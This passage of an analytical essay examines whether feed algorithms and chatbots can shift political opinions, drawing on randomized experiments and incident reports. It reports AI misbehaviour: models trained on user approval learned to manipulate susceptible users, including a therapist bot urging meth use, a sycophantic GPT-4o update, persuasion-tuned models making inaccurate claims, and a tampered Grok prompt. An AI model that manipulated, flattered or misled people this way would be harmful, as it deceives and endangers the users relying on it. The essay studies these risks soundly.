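The main result is less certain than the total of 4,965 participants suggests. Only about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, so the figures in the table come from some 1,200 people and have wide intervals. The null result for switching off the algorithmic feed comes from about 3,760 people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain it.

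The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each kind of feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it also began following more accounts run by conservative activists. Their chronological feeds later contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't switched.

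This would explain why switching off the algorithm does so little, since people go on following the accounts it introduced them to. It could also explain Meta's null results, and it makes opting out of a personalised feed look like a weaker protection. However, the researchers can't rule out a simpler explanation, that people who had deliberately left X's default feed differ from other users, perhaps in personality, and respond differently to the same posts.

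The experiment counts against Nyhan's more general claim. A change of 5.5 points is 550 people in 10,000, and the Trump investigations were about as high-profile as a political issue gets. However, the experiment measured survey answers rather than votes, and it tested seven weeks of a feed rather than a single advertisement. The results fit The Verge's narrower prediction, since party loyalty did not measurably shift. The researchers also found signs that the effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, which looks more like strengthening a leaning than converting opponents.

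The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X set out to change these opinions. The algorithm promoted posts that got a lot of engagement (on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed), and the political tilt may have been a side effect. The tilt also may not have begun under Musk, who had owned the company for more than six months by then. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016.

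### Choosing what to promote

Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm running and rearranged its output, because they had reason to suspect that some kinds of post do more harm than others. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those in a chronological feed. The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Among political tweets, anger was by far the emotion it amplified most. Readers said the selected tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

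Piccardi and colleagues tested whether removing such posts would help. In the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, they ran an experiment on X with 1,256 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked every political post for eight warning signs, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four signs counted as polarising. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved polarising posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

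The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the effects went in opposite directions and were about the same size, which is reassuring. Participants' answers to questions inserted into the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had gone by the final survey. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

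About 74% of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, which fits Chollet's claim that people can't easily tell when someone is adjusting their feed. The researchers also found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts, so a company might be able to adjust feeds, for better or worse, without losing much business.

The effect might have worn off after a week. Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months, using one of five alternative algorithms. One added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. A third promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones, a fourth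 replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and the fifth showed people posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. Only two of the algorithms had a statistically significant effect individually: the one that added news, and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting hostile ones.

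Stray and colleagues point out that 1.5 degrees would reverse about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, but this sounds more impressive than it is because the average rise has been only 0.6 degrees a year. The experiment found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X.

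The effect could be larger if a platform made the change itself. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* notes that the experiment couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. A change for everyone would also alter what users share with each other, and might lead politicians and journalists to write differently. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them because the people around each participant still had their usual feeds. The same arguments apply to a platform that wanted to make people angrier.

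### The experiment nobody has published

These studies are valuable because the researchers assigned feeds at random. People who use X differ in many ways from people who don't, but with random assignment, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the feed caused it. The evidence covers the particular change the researchers made, over days or months, in people who had agreed to take part, whereas Chollet's thread was about control of what people see "over the span of many years".

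The studies also didn't test a version of Chollet's behaviour loop in which the system learns how to produce a chosen belief. X's own algorithm adapts to each user, but it does so to increase engagement. Piccardi's and Stray's teams targeted a political outcome, but their systems sorted posts by fixed criteria and didn't learn from whether a participant's attitudes were changing.

Whether the combination would be much more powerful depends on how differently people respond, which averages can hide. Suppose a kind of post makes the average person two degrees colder towards the other party. If everybody moves by two degrees, an adaptive system gains nothing by choosing whom to show it to. But if one person in ten moves by 20 degrees and the rest don't move at all, the system can find that person and look for something else that works on the other nine. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant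 differences between the groups they had planned to compare, including Democrats and Republicans. That is mildly reassuring, but an adaptive system could use much finer differences than party.

A direct test would give each participant a randomly chosen target opinion on some minor issue. One group's feed would learn from each participant's reactions how to move them towards the target opinion, while another group's feed would promote it by a fixed rule. Comparing the two groups would show how much the learning adds. Researchers would have to measure opinions outside the platform and ask again months later. They would also need informed consent, but people who know a feed is trying to persuade them may resist it.

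Finding out whether existing feeds do this by accident would be harder still. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers lack an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable tools for measuring it. They conclude that nobody can therefore rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The experiments on feeds don't rule out this possibility or the deliberate manipulation Chollet warned about.

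## What has generative AI changed?

A 2018 feed could only choose among posts that people had already written, so it had nothing better to show if none of them would influence a particular user. Generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or video, including chatbots) can write a new message for that user, read the reply and answer any objection. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) write in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailored political messages had been held back by the work of profiling people and writing for each of them, and by the lack of dialogue. They thought language models might soon remove both obstacles.

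A chatbot's operator also gets better information about users' beliefs than a feed's operator, who has to infer them from behaviour. People tell a chatbot what they think, often with their reasons. The feed's operator controls which posts appear and, in Chollet's example, who sees what a user writes, while the chatbot's operator can influence every word of the reply.

Chollet's example needs a crowd to like or attack a user's posts. A chatbot can run the behaviour loop without other people, which is much simpler but removes the social pressure his example relies on. It also leaves nobody else to point out that a reply is misleading. The feed still has a big advantage because people open it anyway, whereas a chatbot can't argue about politics until somebody is willing to talk to it.

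### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, agreement rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

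A smaller study got a different result on that last point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's samples could detect a three-point difference much more reliably, so I'd trust those results more here.

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare these results with political advertising,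 which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' effect, since someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for the other one.

The same group then tested AI against professional persuaders and competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI was more persuasive than they were, even though they picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

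| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Human campaigners are still unlikely to keep up, because no operator would voluntarily slow a chatbot down.

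Chollet worried about what people do as well as what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An operator could therefore prompt quite a lot of political action without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the result may not carry over to more demanding actions.

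### Facts matter more than profiles

Personal data added little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. This personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Lin and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasion when they removed personalisation. When they stopped the model from using facts and evidence, persuasion fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

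These results suggest that, on most political issues, an argument that persuades one person also persuades others, so a system has less to gain by adapting to each user. That counts against Chollet's picture, in which the operator's power comes from knowing each user. But even a chatbot without a profile responds to what the person has just typed, so the experiments measured the value of having a profile, not the value of adapting during the conversation. Such adapting may account for some of the advantage of conversation over a written message.

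One part of the 2025 experiment comes close to the behaviour loop with belief as its goal. Hackenburg's team used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model rated highest. This added 2.32 points with open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 with the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. So the loop can change beliefs, but its effect was modest compared with what a capable model achieves just by arguing. It matters more because it lets people with fewer resources persuade as effectively as some larger models, since it raised a small model that runs on a laptop from roughly 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

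These models seem to persuade mostly by making many checkable claims. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, but it also made the claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

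The falsehoods don't appear to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more convincing. But accuracy didn't help either. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the participant felt lied to. An operator who cares only about persuasion therefore has little reason to make sure the claims are accurate. Lin's team also found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

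### How long does it last, and would anyone listen?

In the 2025 experiment, participants retained 36–42% of the initial change about a month after talking to GPT-4o. Lin's American participants retained about a third after roughly six weeks. The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

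If opinions kept losing 60% of the change every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The 1.9 points suggest that most of the effect fades early and a small part stays, although this comparison across experiments is rough. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. We would need that result to judge Chollet's warning, which was about years of exposure rather than one chat.

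All these participants were paid and had agreed to take part. In the contest with human experts, they typed for a median of 14 minutes about a policy they might never have thought about before. Outside a study, most people would end the conversation. If one person in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 9.4 points, average opinion in the population would move by less than 0.1 points, so an operator's reach can easily matter more than the quality of its arguments.

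Lin's study probably also understates how persuasive covert AI could be. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and this probably made them harder to persuade. A covert operator wouldn't disclose that. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning in two studies with 3,208 people and found that it made them less susceptible. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, and a campaign could also use the same message to discredit an accurate chatbot.

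The companies that run chatbots differ from everybody else in their reach. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay them to do it.

### Chatbots that learn to please

In those experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade. Chatbots can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for much the same reason as a feed that maximises clicks. Companies train their models to get higher ratings from users, and a chatbot can earn a good rating either by being useful or by telling people what they want to hear.

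In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to win the approval of simulated users. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a therapist urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. A company that checked average behaviour would probably miss this. Extra safety training helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

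The researchers designed the susceptible users, so we can't tell from the study how many real people would react that way. But it does qualify the finding that personalisation hardly matters, because factual arguments may work about equally well on most people while flattery and encouragement seriously harm a few.

Something similar but milder happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it so flattering and so ready to endorse bad ideas that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together with other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the evaluation results looked good and users in the trial seemed to like it.

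This is the behaviour loop with approval as the reward, running at one of the largest AI companies. It wasn't a plan to change anyone's politics, and flattery mostly pushes people further towards what they already think. The company noticed the flattery partly because it was ridiculous enough for users to post online, and a subtler version might have stayed in place.

### Feeds of generated video

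Generative AI now also makes some of the content in social media feeds. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds of short AI-generated videos. People still typed descriptions of the videos they wanted to make, and the recommender system selected from the results as it would from any other posts. OpenAI said at the launch that users could instruct Sora's recommender in ordinary language, which is close to the control Chollet had asked for.

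A platform could go further and generate videos itself instead of waiting for someone to make the right post. It could show slightly different versions to different users and keep whichever got the reaction it wanted. This would fit Chollet's description better than anything available in 2018, but the text experiments are a reason not to assume that tailored videos would be much more persuasive than one good video shown to everyone.

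AI-generated video doesn't automatically attract an audience. OpenAI (2025) described a covert operation that used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared them further or that the media had covered them. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers.

### A company that changes the instructions

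Companies were the first group Chollet feared would use AI to manipulate people. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI, which by then also owned X, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said this broke its rules and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

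xAI didn't say who made the change. Many people suspected Musk because he had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, but that isn't evidence that he ordered it. Either explanation is troubling. If xAI's account is right, one employee could alter what a chatbot told people across a large social network, without retraining the model and apparently without anyone else's approval.

Grok's remarks about South Africa failed as manipulation because they came up even in conversations about baseball, and people noticed within hours. There was also no feedback loop, since the instruction was the same for every user and didn't depend on how they reacted. A competent operator would tell the model to lean slightly one way when the subject came up naturally, and no single user could detect that from their own conversations. Publishing the prompts makes this harder, but a company can also put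 a political leaning into a model during training, where outsiders can't read it. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that suppliers could influence political contests just by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Governments that borrow a chatbot

The other operator was a government. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, a report on a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people, who seem to have done honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The campaign was mainly meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and partly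 to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

ChatGPT's part in this was fairly small. The operators used it for fake leaked documents and scripts of fake audio recordings, but mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Such reports are a poor guide to success, since people have reason to exaggerate to their boss. But some of the fabricated stories travelled far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the highest rating it had given any campaign it disrupted.

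The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. They also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but hardly anyone liked, viewed or answered them. The operators succeeded by getting editors to accept articles, which is a very old technique. OpenAI was struck by how closely both campaigns resembled those of "the pre-AI age".

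In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), OpenAI reported two campaigns that probably originated in China. One posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread meaningfully. The company has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres, and some interest in showing that it catches abusers. It also sees only what people do with its own models, so its reports would miss someone using an open model and the reward method from the 2025 experiment.

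These cases differ greatly from Chollet's scenario of a government that controls the platform itself. The Russians and Iranians had to reach an American chatbot through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and then find an audience on other people's websites. AI saved them work but didn't give them control of the feed or access to users' data. A government that controls its country's chatbots and social media would have both, and it wouldn't depend on accounts that OpenAI could close.

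### Who makes Chollet's argument now?

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French language-model company Mistral AI, has given the clearest recent version of Chollet's argument. In an interview with Le Monde at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, published as *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence are often 'distraction tactics'*, he said the real risk in the near future was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote". He had already warned of an oligopoly in information and called assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok potential "thought control instruments".

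Mensch sells an alternative to those assistants. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) describes Mistral as competing with much richer rivals by releasing open models. At the summit, Mensch also urged countries to build their own AI infrastructure (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). If voters and governments see American chatbots as instruments of thought control, Mistral gains customers. If they worry about AI-made biological weapons instead, they may want restrictions on open models, which would hurt Mistral more than most AI companies.

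His interest doesn't make him wrong, and the Grok case supports his worry about concentration. But the experiments don't support the word "massive", and he repeats the weakest part of Chollet's case when he calls other warnings a distraction, since one danger doesn't make another less likely. Having more suppliers would limit what any one company could do to public opinion, but it would also give more people access to persuasive models, including people who create fake journalists.

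Vargiu and Nai, who don't sell a chatbot, also ask who controls the ability to persuade. They want companies to disclose what they train their models to do, and limits on political outreach by AI. Chollet doesn't seem to have said publicly how generative AI affects his warning.
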